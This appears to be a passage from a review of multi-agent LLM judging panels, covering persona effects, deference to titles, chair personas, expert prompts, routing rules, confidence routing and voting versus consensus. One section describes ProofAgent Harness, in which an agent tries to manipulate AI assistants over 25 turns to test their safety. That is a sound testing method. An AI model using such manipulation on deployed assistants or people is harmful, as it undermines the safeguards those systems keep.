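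The single judge's essay scores came within 0.14 points of the human average, while the strict–lenient panel's final scores were 0.59 points below that average. Two neutral judges who discussed the essays gave scores much closer to the single judge's. Song and colleagues conclude that the panel's larger error comes mainly from the opposed roles rather than from discussion.

That holds for the level of the scores but less well for the ranking of the essays. The strict judge alone ranked the essays about as well as the single judge did. Two neutral judges ranked them worse after discussion, with a correlation of 0.451 instead of 0.504, and adding the strict and lenient roles lowered it to 0.424. So about two thirds of the loss on essays appeared without the roles. On summaries, most of the loss appeared when the roles were added.

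The lenient judge alone had the smallest errors on both tasks, although it ranked the texts less well than the single judge. The human markers were generous, so almost any prompt that raises scores would bring a model's scores closer to theirs. If the markers had been harsher, the strict judge might have had the smallest errors.

The models also differ widely, which the averages do not show. On essays, the GPT-4o mini panel's mean fell from 3.08 before discussion to 2.45 at the end, and the larger Qwen model's fell from 2.76 to 2.32. The largest Gemma model's mean stayed between 3.50 and 3.57, and the smallest Gemma model's rose from 3.50 to 3.61. Removing the roles does not always reduce the error. For the middle-sized Gemma model, the neutral panel had a larger error on essays (1.035) than the strict–lenient one (0.922).

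### How far each role shifts the first score

Song and colleagues report that leniency has only about a tenth of the effect of strictness. But they measured both shifts from the human reference, and the models scored below that reference even without a persona. A lenient prompt that raises a low score to the human average therefore counts as having almost no effect. The single judge's score is a better baseline for measuring how a role prompt affects a model.

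| Shift in mean score | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, from the human reference | −0.75 | +0.09 |
| Essays, from the single judge | −0.61 | +0.23 |
| Summaries, from the human reference | −0.61 | −0.06 |
| Summaries, from the single judge | −0.26 | +0.29 |

Measured this way, leniency has more than a third of the effect of strictness on essays, and slightly more effect than strictness on summaries. The summaries comparison has its own flaw, because the single judge's prompt for that task already calls the judge a "strict and consistent evaluator". A neutral prompt would probably have given higher scores, making the strict shift larger and the lenient one smaller. The essay prompt contains no such phrase, so the essay figures are more reliable, and they show that strictness has the larger effect, though far less than ten times larger.

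Part of this asymmetry may come from the wording of the two roles, which is the same as in the phone-essay example. The strict prompt requires clear evidence, which affects every essay that would otherwise get a 4, but the lenient prompt's minimum of 3 changes nothing for an essay that would get a 3 anyway.

Judges can also become stricter without a strict persona. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, a 2026 comparison of 60 judge designs, found that longer, more detailed prompts cut the judges' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%, and that the rate fell in nine of ten models. Prompt length cannot explain the difference between Song and colleagues' strict and lenient judges, because their prompts are about equally long. But a designer who gives one agent a detailed persona and another a single line may make the first stricter by accident. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an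 audit of essay scoring, rewording the rubric partly changed which models were the most severe.

Personas seem to affect judgements less when the criterion is firm. In *SLMJury* (2026), judges decided whether solutions were correct. The accuracy of the best small judge varied by less than a tenth of a percentage point across six personas, including a strict and a lenient one. Weaker judges varied more. Llama-3.1-8B lost about 10 points of accuracy as a lenient judge because it began to accept wrong answers that had plausible reasoning. An essay rubric is looser than an answer key, so even good models may respond more to their roles when they mark essays.

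### Why the panel ends nearer the strict judge

If the two judges influenced each other equally, the panel's final score would be halfway between their solo averages, at 3.15 on essays and 3.95 on summaries. The actual score was about 0.25 lower on essays and 0.12 lower on summaries. In the two-agent formula, this gives the strict judge's first score a weight of 80% on essays and 71% on summaries. Song and colleagues call this pull toward the strict judge "strict-stance dominance".

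Some of the drop in essay scores may be unrelated to roles, because the neutral panel also ended about 0.1 below the single judge on essays. If discussing these essays lowers any panel's average by that much, the strict judge's weight is nearer 69%, still well over half.

The instructions for revising scores could also have biased the result toward the strict judge. On essays, the lenient judge must lower any score it gave without evidence, but the strict judge is told only that it "may" raise a score that was too harsh. The instructions for summaries are more even, telling the strict judge to raise scores that were too harsh and the lenient judge to lower scores that were too generous. Yet the strict judge had a similar advantage on summaries, so the uneven wording is unlikely to be the main cause.

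The rule that judges accept only points they can verify may matter more, because flaws are often easier to verify than merits. The strict judge can point to a missing conclusion, while the lenient judge often argues that nothing serious is wrong, which no single passage can confirm. The rule would then favour the strict judge even though it sounds neutral, but the experiment does not test this.

Tests that gave the two roles to different models produced mixed evidence that a panel mostly follows its strict member. On essays, the panel's error was 1.143 when the smaller Qwen model was strict and the largest Gemma model lenient, and 0.746 with the roles swapped. That fits the pattern, because Qwen alone was much less accurate than Gemma in the strict role. A panel of two Gemma models did not fit, as it did slightly better when the worse strict judge had the strict role. None of the four mixed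 panels beat the best single judge.

### Hiding the scores

The strict judge's low score might itself anchor the lenient judge to a lower score. To test this, Song and colleagues removed the scores from the messages and replaced every number in the written reasons with a placeholder, so the judges could still read each other's arguments but not the scores.

Hiding the scores lowered the panel's average further on both tasks and increased its errors relative to the human markers, which suggests that anchoring on the low number did not cause the damage. The final gap between the judges also widened, from 0.18 to 0.39 on essays and from 0.08 to 0.22 on summaries. With the scores hidden, the panel's average almost exactly matched what the strict judge would have given alone.

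This counts against the simple anchoring account, but the visible scores still brought the judges closer together, and each judge's score seems to have influenced the other's. When the strict judge can see the lenient judge's 4, it knows how far apart they are. Without the scores, the strict judge reads only praise, and the lenient judge reads only criticism that could be worth half a point or two points. Showing the scores may have limited the harm the arguments were doing.

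Two of the six models, GPT-4o mini and the larger Qwen, made slightly smaller errors on essays when the scores were hidden, even though their judges ended further apart. But hiding the scores is a poor remedy for most panels of this kind. Replacing the opposed roles with neutral ones did much more to reduce the average error.

### Titles and the agent that holds its position

A title such as "Judge" gives an agent no instruction to rate high or low, so it should mainly affect how willing agents are to change their ratings and how much they defer to one another. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested nine titles in *ChatEval*, keeping the rest of the role description the same. Three titles suggest formal position (Judge, Foreman, Management), three personal respect (Supervisor, Leader, Mentor) and three knowledge (Specialist, Expert, Attorney).

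Two agents discussed which of two texts was better. An agent called General Public always spoke first, the titled agent replied, and they alternated for 12 turns. At set points, the program asked each agent to score both texts on a 10-point scale and kept the scores out of the conversation. An agent's choice was the text it scored higher, and a tie counted as neutral. The researchers then measured how often General Public's choice matched the one the titled agent had made at turn 2.

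Agreement usually rose, mostly by turn 4. With DeepSeek R1 and the Expert title, General Public matched the Expert on 82.5% of 80 comparisons before the Expert had spoken, on 92.5% at turn 4 and on 95% at turn 12. The increases were smaller with GPT-4o, partly because its titled agents gave ties in 12% to 45% of cases. General Public's agreement with GPT-4o's Expert rose from 85% to 100% by turn 4 when the Expert preferred one text, but fell from 21% to zero when the Expert gave a tie.

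The researchers conclude that authority works only when the agent takes a clear position. But the measure does not rule out another possibility, because it fixes the titled agent's choice at turn 2. If both agents later abandoned the tie and chose the same text, the measure would still record no agreement.

Speaking order also complicates the result. General Public always had the advantage of speaking first, so a titled agent that won the argument overcame a disadvantage. But the researchers never reversed the order, and an untitled second speaker might also have persuaded General Public.

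In a second experiment, the researchers took conversations between two General Public agents and changed only the second agent's name. The agents then gave scores after reading the same words as before. The table shows how often the second agent's choice at turn 2 matched the opening speaker's choice at turn 1. The range for GPT-4o covers eight of the nine titles.

| Second agent's name | GPT-4o, first dataset | DeepSeek R1, first dataset | DeepSeek R1, second dataset |
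|---|---|---|---|
| General Public | 91% | 94% | 87% |
| A title | 54–74% | 80–88% | 85–92% |

An ordinary second speaker mostly agreed with the first. In the first two columns, a second speaker with a title agreed less often, so the title may have weakened the first speaker's advantage. Choi, Kwon and colleagues therefore argue that authority bias comes less from active deference than from titled agents holding their positions while ordinary ones are flexible.

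The later turns support the part about deference. With DeepSeek R1 on the first dataset, General Public matched the second agent's choice by turn 4 in 98.8% of cases when that agent had no title, and in 96% to 100% when it had one. The title created more disagreements at the start, and General Public gave way in nearly all of them, but the title did not make General Public more compliant at the end.

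Whether titled agents hold their positions is less certain. Nobody asked them for a private rating before the discussion or tracked their choices after turn 2. A title may only change the first score, since an agent called Judge might prefer a different text from the start. In the second experiment, the titled agent had not written the messages under its name.

The ranking of titles is also uncertain. In the free discussions on the first dataset, GPT-4o's General Public agent moved about 2 points towards agents with formal titles by turn 4, and about 8 points towards those without. With the wording held fixed, it moved almost 9 points towards the Judge, more than towards the Expert or the Leader.

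### Deference to the same message

Scripted messages can isolate deference, because a scripted agent has no first score of its own and cannot be stubborn. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone and then again after reading messages from six scripted peers. In one condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Giving one peer a title such as "team leader" raised the share of right answers that the models abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%, and slightly lowered the share of wrong answers that they corrected, from 32.7% to 30.4%.

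These models deferred to a titled agent, but a unanimous group swayed them far more. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers if no peer had a title and 65.0% if one did.

Access to the evidence may reduce the effect of an agent's role. In one experiment in *EAIR* (2026), reviewing agents received an identical wrong conclusion from a vice president, a senior lawyer, an intern or an unlabelled agent. The outcomes differed by whether the reviewer had opened any of the underlying records, not by who had reported the conclusion. A marker has the same protection if it rereads the essay.

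Some results that look like deference have other possible causes. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), agents that had already answered correctly accepted a false finding in 77% to 89% of cases when it was written as prose and attributed to a radiologist. When the same claim appeared as output from a software tool, the rate was as low as 8%. The wording, format and channel changed along with the source, and the study had only 20 cases, so it does not attribute the difference to the radiologist's authority.

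The importance of these effects depends on how much agents change their positions. In the debates of *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents ended with their initial choice in 92% to 97% of cases. Even when the program forced a peer to disagree, the agents that received its argument changed their choice only 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in natural debates. The forced argument weakened Qwen3.8-27B's endorsement of its own position from 6.76 to 5.54, so an agent's rating can change even when its choice does not. If agents barely change their positions, the panel's result depends mostly on how their roles shape their first scores.

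### Medical roles with fixed views

Giving an agent a specialist's role can also give it opinions that the prompt never mentions. In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated the case of a child who develops severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms soon after an infection. Doctors disagree about whether a streptococcal infection can cause such symptoms. The proposed condition is known as PANDAS. GPT-4o agents with different medical roles talked to a moderator, wrote notes in a shared record and, outside the conversation, answered questions about their beliefs.

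All the roles started with the same record but interpreted it differently. The psychiatrist treated the case as severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and, when asked why it had not ordered a test for the infection, replied, "Because we don't do strep tests." The neurologist argued that the infection is so common that its presence doesn't show it was the cause. The immunologist compared the case to other autoimmune conditions that follow infections.

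The researchers then gave the agents a bulletin stating that the American Academy of Pediatrics had recognised the syndrome as a research focus. The pediatrician moved from sceptical to neutral by the third encounter and believed in an infectious cause by the fifteenth. Without the bulletin, it had only reached neutral by the fifteenth. The neurologist did not change its view, and it kept citing a study as a refutation of the infectious cause, although the study did not refute it.

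The misuse of that study is better evidence of a fixed view than the response to the bulletin. Official interest in a syndrome is weak evidence about its cause, so the neurologist had some reason to ignore the bulletin, and the pediatrician may have been responding to the academy's name.

The role also affected what the pediatrician would say. When the researchers asked it for ten possible diagnoses before asking for its position, it ranked a closely related syndrome first by the second encounter. But it was still sceptical at the tenth encounter when asked directly whether infection was the cause. The model could evidently produce the diagnosis, but the cautious persona did not endorse it. A designer who sees only the rating would miss this difference.

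These views then spread through the shared record. Moore and colleagues ran the specialists in six different orders and found that rheumatologists raised the pediatrician's belief most when they came early, while neurologists had the least effect. This shows that assigning a specialty can partly determine the judgement before the discussion starts, but the study used one invented case with no agreed answer, so it cannot show which role was right.

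### A persona for the chair

Many panels have a chair or moderator who issues the final answer, so the group's result follows that agent by design, and its persona matters even if no other agent defers to it. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how much the chair's persona matters. Seven agents in a simulated surgical department discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The program generated the case reports and risk assessments once and replayed them unchanged, so only the prompts of the chair and its deputy varied. Each case ran three times with each kind of chair.

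| Chair's persona | Ruled to operate now | All three runs agreed | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

The chair intended surgery in at least 88% of rulings with every persona, so the persona mostly affected whether the chair chose to operate at once or order more tests first. On ten of the cases, replacing the model behind the chair and deputy changed the share of rulings for immediate surgery by 3 to 20 percentage points, much less than the autocratic and avoidant personas did.

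Some of this is instruction-following, because the autocratic prompt told the chair to rule quickly and dismiss certain objections. When the researchers removed such rules and described only character traits, the autocratic chair still operated at once in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant one in 15%. The deputy's prompt changed too, so the chair's persona may not explain the whole difference.

The two strong personas also made repeated runs agree more often, but this doesn't show that they were more reliable. A chair that rules the same way 93% of the time would give the same ruling in all three runs about 81% of the time (0.93³ + 0.07³), even if it ignored the differences between patients, and the observed 85% is only slightly higher. An examiner that gives almost every essay a 2 would look consistent for the same reason.

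One patient had trouble walking, with signs of fluid build-up in the brain and pressure on the spinal cord. Without a persona, the chair reached three different conclusions in three runs. With an autocratic persona, it chose surgery every time and never mentioned the fluid. In the real case, surgeons operated on the neck first, but the patient continued to deteriorate and later needed a shunt to drain the fluid.

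A moderator's persona can also affect agreement within a discussion. In Reza's debates, a "Consensus Builder" moderator produced more agreement than a neutral one.

### Whether an expert persona knows more

An agent prompted to act as a cardiologist might deserve extra influence if it knew more about hearts than the same model without a persona. *Principled Personas* (2025) proposes measuring the expert persona's advantage by subtracting the performance of the same model without a persona from the performance with one. The difference should at least not be negative.

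Expert personas often make models less accurate on factual questions. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert prompt and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, a small model without a persona correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. When prompted as a mathematics expert, it counted nine ways to roll a total below 3, when there is only one.

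Personas did improve tasks that depend on format, tone or caution. A "Safety Monitor" role raised one model's refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Like the strict examiner role, it shifts a threshold, which seems easier to do with a prompt than supplying a missing fact. However, Hu and colleagues tested small or old models, and the ones trained to reason at length responded differently.

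*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of personas on accuracy in earlier studies as small, uneven and hard to predict. One of the studies it cites is *Playing Pretend: Expert Personas Don't Improve Factual Accuracy* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025).

Their own experiment used newer models and open-ended tasks from real conversations, and ran each task with and without the role the user had assigned. A model judge rated how expert the answers were in depth and reasoning. On a scale converted to percentage points, the persona raised this rating by 18 to 20 points for four Qwen3.5 models and 7.7 for GPT-5.4, but not at all for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It is unclear whether the answers were also more correct, because that result changed direction when a different model judged them.

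The depth a persona adds to an answer can still be useful to a panel. In one task about detecting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, the model described a generic prediction program when it had no persona. When the prompt included the words "as a data scientist", the model also warned that the usual treatment with fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury. The persona cannot have taught the model this, but it led the model to mention the danger, which another agent could then check.

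The same personas made every model 17 to 30 points worse at following explicit instructions, such as length limits or required words. They also tended to add unsupported details, most often statistics and the names of people or institutions, largely because the answers were longer. Both problems could affect a panel, because its agents have to follow a rubric and may mistake another agent's invented statistic for evidence.

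Results also differ by field. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), the best expert prompts raised average scores slightly in medicine (from 4.39 to 4.46) and psychology, while answers without a role scored higher in finance, law, science and technology. However, in a simulated tumour board that Bai and colleagues cite, specialist roles changed GPT-5's language but not its decisions.

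A designer should not give an agent's score more weight just because its prompt calls it an expert. To test whether the role improves accuracy, the designer can have the same model rate the same cases without it and compare both sets of ratings with a reference. If the expert's ratings are no closer to the reference, the agent may still raise useful points, but the other agents have no reason to defer to its score.

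## Routing rules: who speaks next and when the panel stops

A routing rule is an instruction that a designer writes in advance for the program that runs the panel. It governs one of four decisions the program makes after each reply: which agent speaks next, whether to hold another round, whose answer the panel adopts, and when to hand the case to a person. The simplest routing rules are fixed and random speaking orders. Influence weights also steer a panel towards some agents' ratings, but they are not routing rules because researchers estimate them afterwards.

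A full set of rules for marking essays out of 10 can be short:

1. Every agent rates the essay privately. If the gap between the highest and lowest ratings is more than 4, a teacher marks the essay instead.
2. If the gap is at most 1, or the panel has held five rounds, go to step 4.
3. Show the agent farthest from the median the other agents' ratings and reasons, ask it to rate the essay again, and return to step 2.
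4. Report the average of the latest ratings.

### One set of ratings, two results

Suppose again that three agents privately rate an essay 8, 5 and 5, and the agent with the 8 speaks first. This time, an agent changes its rating only when the program sends the agent back, and each time it moves the rating halfway to a target. Under the rules above, the target is the median, and in a second version it is the first speaker's 8.

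Under the rules above, the median is 5, so the program sends back the agent that rated 8. That agent moves to 6.5, leaving a gap of 1.5, and then to 5.75, leaving a gap of 0.75. The panel stops with a mean of 5.25.

Suppose the designer changes only step 3. The program uses the first speaker's 8 as a draft mark and prompts the other two agents to reconsider their ratings in light of it. Both move from 5 to 6.5 and then to 7.25. The gap is again 0.75, and the panel stops with a mean of 7.5.

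The essay, the private ratings, the stopping threshold and the agents' willingness to change their ratings are the same in both cases, so the 2.25-point difference comes entirely from the rule for choosing who rates again. Both panels report agreement. Without discussion, the mean rating would have been 6.

A stricter threshold makes the difference larger, because the panel needs more rounds to meet it.

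| Stop when the gap is at most | Mean, outlier sent back | Mean, others sent back |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 5.50 | 7.00 |
| 1 | 5.25 | 7.50 |
| 0.5 | 5.13 | 7.75 |

Both rules have some justification. The first treats an outlier as a probable mistake, and the second resembles an exam board where a senior marker proposes a mark and colleagues comment on it.

### Calling on the dissenter or the quietest agent

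A program can also call on an outlier to explain its reasons to the others, instead of sending it back to reconsider. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for "hidden-profile" tasks, in which each agent holds a different clue and only the combined clues reveal the right answer. In one example, three agents choose between two apartments. The facts they share favour apartment A, but their private clues together favour B.

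After every message, each agent privately reports how likely it thinks each answer is. The program then follows these steps:

1. Choose a type of request, based on measures such as how much the agents disagree and whether the last message added anything new.
2. To challenge the leading answer or clarify a disagreement, call on the agent whose probabilities are farthest from the group's average.
3. To get new evidence, call on the agent that has spoken least.
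4. Stop when the program calls a vote, when the discussion meets an early-stopping condition, or at a maximum number of rounds. The agents then vote separately, and their stated confidence breaks ties.

One measure in step 1 checks for premature agreement. It applies when, early in the discussion, the leading answer has an average probability above 0.70 but the last message scored below 0.30 for new evidence.

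Averaged over 12 models, the best version of Babu and colleagues' system got 83% of the tasks right, compared with 26% for agents that spoke in a fixed rotation. The choice of speaker probably explains little of this difference. In a test with Qwen3-8B, the researchers kept the request the same and changed only who received it. The dissenter-or-quietest rule scored only slightly better than rotation on their measure of discussion quality, and always calling on the most dissenting agent scored worse than choosing at random. The content of the request seems to matter more. When the researchers removed the request that draws out quiet agents, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 83.5%, averaged over four versions of the system.

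The system also has a statistical guarantee. Before committing to a request, the program tries the alternatives from the same point in the discussion and calculates how far its first choice falls short of the best one. It replaces the first choice if the shortfall exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set from earlier discussions so that a chosen share of first choices would pass. The guarantee covers only the discussion's score, so a discussion that meets it can still end with a wrong answer.

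In these tasks, a quiet agent may hold a clue that nobody else has. When three agents mark the same essay, they have all read the same text, so the quiet one may have nothing to add. The rule is better suited to panels whose members see different material, such as a surgeon with the scans and a neurologist with the examination notes.

### A moderator that cannot see the problem

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, leave the choice of speaker to a moderator agent, which reads the jurors' conversation but not the problem or the solution they are discussing. The jurors look for faulty steps in long pieces of mathematical reasoning, and each one lists the errors it finds before it sees anyone else's list. The discussion then runs as follows:

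1. The moderator gives priority to jurors in an unresolved disagreement, and calls back any juror that has been silent for two turns or more.
2. It asks that juror to clarify a point, and to defend or concede it. Every juror must speak at least once per round.
3. The discussion ends when a full round adds no new argument, when everyone agrees, when the arguments start to repeat, or when it reaches a cap on turns.
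4. The panel adopts an error if a majority of jurors endorsed it, or if one juror raised it and nobody contested it.

A moderator that could read the solution would judge the errors itself and could then suppress a dissenter by never calling on it. In the 8-5-5 example, a moderator that favoured the 8 could keep sending back the agents with the 5s. Hiding the problem makes this harder but not impossible, since the jurors quote the solution when they argue. Wang and colleagues did not compare their moderator with one that could see the problem, so the benefit of hiding it is unknown. Even with a blind moderator and the same jurors, changing the moderator's model shifted the final score by up to 2.6 points for one jury and 3.7 for another.

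That score measures accuracy against errors that people had marked in 200 solutions. It combines the share of faulty steps the jury found with the share of sound steps it left alone, and 100 is perfect. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 after discussion, while the best of the three scored about 69 alone. A single GPT-5.4 judge scored 83.9. Most of the jury's gain came from pooling the private lists, which means accepting every error that any juror had listed. Discussion did better than pooling in four of six juries and worse in two.

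### Silencing the lowest-ranked agent

Zargari Marandi tested a "rank-adaptive" protocol on 20 macroeconomic events, such as a wildfire that halted oil production. Three small models forecast each event's effect on inflation over two rounds, and the researcher repeated every discussion five times. The protocol has three steps:

1. In round one, the agents answer in random order, without seeing one another's answers.
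2. A separate judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5. Agents with higher scores are more likely to go early in the next round, and the agent with the lowest score has to sit it out.
3. In round two, the remaining agents read the first-round answers and forecast again. The discussion then ends, whatever the gap.

This protocol averaged 0.647 on a measure of how much of the initial disagreement disappeared, where 1 is the maximum. Without ranking or silencing, it averaged 0.359. Agents that never saw one another's answers still averaged 0.325, partly because the measure counts any increase in disagreement as zero, so random changes raise the average. Ordinary discussion therefore added almost no detectable convergence, and nearly all the extra convergence came with ranking and silencing.

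Silencing is the more likely cause. In this protocol, agents don't read answers from their own round, so changing the order of the last round can't change which answers they have seen. Silencing can also remove disagreement between ratings without changing anyone's forecast. If the judge silences the agent that gave the 8 in the 8-5-5 example, only the two 5s remain. The paper doesn't specify whether the final calculation includes the silenced agent's forecast. If the forecast is left out, some of the measured "consensus" comes from removing a dissenter.

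Zargari Marandi did not measure whether the forecasts were accurate. The only check on the judge's competence used five pairs of comments, each with one relevant comment and one on an unrelated topic such as holiday photos. The judge preferred the relevant comment every time, but this doesn't show that it can tell a good forecast from a slightly worse one.

### Giving the floor to the most confident agent

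Confidence is a tempting basis for routing because agents will state it whenever the program asks. A September 2026 audit by Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, examined 4,181 discussions of olympiad-style mathematics problems between three identical gpt-oss-120b agents. The rule was:

1. Every agent privately gives an answer and a confidence score from 1 to 100.
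2. The agent with the highest confidence speaks. If several are tied, the first one on the list speaks.
3. That agent writes a public message without seeing the others' private answers.
4. After four turns, the agents hold two approval rounds, in which an answer needs unanimous approval. If the submitted answer fails an outside check, the agents can start another cycle with a hint.

In one discussion, the agents privately answered 27, 24 and 30, each with a confidence of 78. The correct answer was 27, and the tie-break happened to pick the agent that had given that answer. That agent then wrote 24 in its public message, although no agent had publicly suggested it. The panel recovered in the next round and submitted 27.

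This turn illustrates the three things Jiang and colleagues measured: whether the rule picks a correct agent, whether stated confidence matches accuracy, and whether the chosen agent keeps its answer. They repeated the audit with Gemma 4 31B and with multiple-choice biology questions. The table shows how often the rule picked a correct answer, compared with choosing an agent at random and with a perfect rule that picks a correct answer whenever there is one.

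| Model and task | Most confident | Random | Perfect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, mathematics | 49.7% | 49.0% | 54.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, biology | 53.2% | 56.9% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 39.9% | 45.5% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 36.2% | 47.4% | 56.6% |

Choosing the most confident agent was barely better than choosing at random in the first setting and worse than random in the other three. No selection rule could have helped much in the first setting, because the agents were copies of one model and were usually all correct or all wrong. Only 1,184 of 11,122 turns included both a correct and a wrong answer. A good choice could have helped more with the Gemma agents, but the most confident one was often wrong.

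The agents were also overconfident. On the mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b's stated confidence averaged 79%, but 52% of its answers were correct. For Gemma, the figures were 84% and 49%.

Stated confidence still contained some information about correctness. Jiang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For gpt-oss-120b on mathematics, it was 0.72. This figure compares answers to different problems, so the agents could score well just by being more confident about easy problems than hard ones. A router, however, has to choose between agents working on the same problem. When the researchers compared only answers from the same turn, AUROC fell to 0.57.

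A router trained to predict which answers were correct, using more information than confidence alone, had a higher AUROC (0.81) but picked a correct answer no more often (49.9%). Its most useful input was the round number, which is the same for every agent in a turn and so can't by itself distinguish between their answers.

A simple correction fixes the overconfidence. Jiang and colleagues used half the problems to measure how often answers at each stated confidence were right, then used those rates to correct the confidence scores on the other half. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to less than one. This doesn't help to choose a speaker, because the correction never ranks a less confident agent above a more confident one. It may help to decide when to stop or call in a person, if those decisions depend on a confidence threshold. Before the correction,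 75% of answers had a confidence of at least 70%, and 59% of those were right. After it, only 14% of answers reached that threshold, but 91% of those were right. The researchers did not rerun the discussions with the corrected scores.

On the mathematics problems with gpt-oss-120b, the chosen agent's public answer differed from its private one 20.4% of the time. In 62.4% of these cases, the new answer matched nothing in the discussion that the agent could read, so most changes were not copying. The changes lowered accuracy by 1.7 points in this setting but raised it by 0.9 to 12.2 points in the other three. The same thing could happen on a rating panel, where an agent might be chosen to speak when its private rating is 8 and then publicly give a 6.

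The panel as a whole solved 89.2% of the mathematics problems, while one agent revising its own work solved 78.8%. The panel used 12.8 times as many tokens, so the extra computation could explain the gain.

None of these tasks involved ratings, and confidence in an essay mark may behave differently. A designer can run the same check on essays that people have already marked, by testing whether the most confident agent's rating is closer to the human marks than a randomly chosen agent's. If it isn't, there is no reason to route by confidence.

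### Another round only when scores differ

Discussing every item is wasteful if the agents already agree on most of them. Bousetouane (2026), in *ProofAgent Harness*, describes a system that reopens only contested scores. It tests AI assistants, such as ones for customer support or medical triage, by having another agent try to manipulate them over 25 turns. Three jurors then judge the transcript:

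1. A rigorous, a lenient and a contrarian juror each score the assistant from 0 to 10 on criteria such as safety.
2. For each criterion, the program subtracts the lowest score from the highest. If the result is within a threshold that the designer sets, the scores stand.
3. If it is above the threshold, the jurors read one another's reasons and score that criterion again. They do this once in the "Delphi" setting, and may do it several times in the "debate" setting.
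4. The program reports the median, along with a confidence figure of 1 − gap / 10. It flags contested scores so that people can review them.

The confidence figure measures only how closely the jurors agree. In the 8-5-5 example, it starts at 0.7 and rises to 0.925 under both routing rules, although the median is 5 under one and 7.25 under the other. The system records dissent only when a juror scores well below the median, so the 8 in this example would not count.

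Reopening only some scores can also change how the items rank. Suppose a second essay has private ratings of 7, 7 and 6. Its mean is 6.67, higher than the first essay's 6, and its ratings are close enough for the panel to stop. If the program sends the first essay back to its lower raters to reconsider their scores in light of the 8, that essay ends at 7.5 and overtakes the second, which no agent rated again.

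The threshold can't catch an error that all the jurors share, but Bousetouane's system partly guards against this by warning when an assistant's scores are unusually high and similar across all the criteria.

The experiments compared scores from versions of the system that ran on large models with scores from a version that ran on a small one. In seven of eight comparisons, the two overall scores were within 0.4 points of each other. In the eighth, a customer-support assistant got 6.6 from the large-model version and 9.0 from the small one. The experiments did not check the scores against human ratings, so it is impossible to tell which of these two scores was more accurate.

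### Voting or consensus

When the discussion ends, the program has to turn the agents' answers into one. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared two ways of doing this, using panels of three agents with expert personas.

| | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| First possible decision | Round one | After three rounds |
| Condition | More than 50%, more than 66%, or all of the agents agree | One answer wins the vote |
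| If the condition is not met | Another round | Another round |
| Limit | Five rounds | Five rounds |

The researchers tried three levels of consensus and four kinds of vote. In simple voting, each agent picks one answer. In ranked voting, it ranks the answers, and in cumulative voting it divides up to 25 points among them. In approval voting, it can vote for as many answers as it likes. Approval voting left 59% of cases undecided because agents often approved every answer, so the averages below leave it out. The researchers tested two sizes of Llama 3, which is now very old. The table gives the results for the smaller one, which has 8 billion parameters.

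| Task | One agent, reasoning step by step | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

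Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus works better for knowledge tasks, where it beat voting by 2.8 points on average, and that voting works better for reasoning tasks, where it beat consensus by 13.2. They suggest that consensus catches small errors because several agents check the same statement, while voting lets agents explore different lines of reasoning.

The conclusion about reasoning depends on two tasks, since voting and consensus scored almost the same on StrategyQA. The lead on knowledge tasks is small, and chance may explain part of it. In a panel of three, two agents make up 66.7%, which passes both the 50% and the 66% consensus thresholds. The two rules were therefore the same in practice, yet their scores differed by 3.5 points on StrategyQA.

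The comparison also changed the length of the discussion, because voting panels had to talk for three rounds before they could vote. They took 3.38 rounds on average, while consensus panels took 1.42. Many consensus panels must have agreed in the first round, which left little time for objections. In a separate test on StrategyQA, more rounds before the vote slightly lowered accuracy, but the test did not cover the two tasks on which voting clearly beat consensus. Having every agent draft an answer alone before the discussion raised performance by up to 3.3%.

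A simple vote works less well for ratings than for multiple-choice answers. If three agents give ratings of 8, 5 and 5, then 5 wins, but ratings of 8, 6 and 5 produce a three-way tie. The median can be calculated in both cases because it doesn't require any agents to agree.

Voting works even less well on lists of flaws. When Wang and colleagues accepted only the faulty steps that a majority of jurors had listed, they found 38% to 63% of the real errors, because jurors rarely named exactly the same steps. Under their rule that an error stands unless it is contested, a single juror's finding can survive. An essay panel that votes on flaws could similarly discard a real flaw, such as a missing conclusion, because only one agent noticed it.

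### Sending disagreements to people

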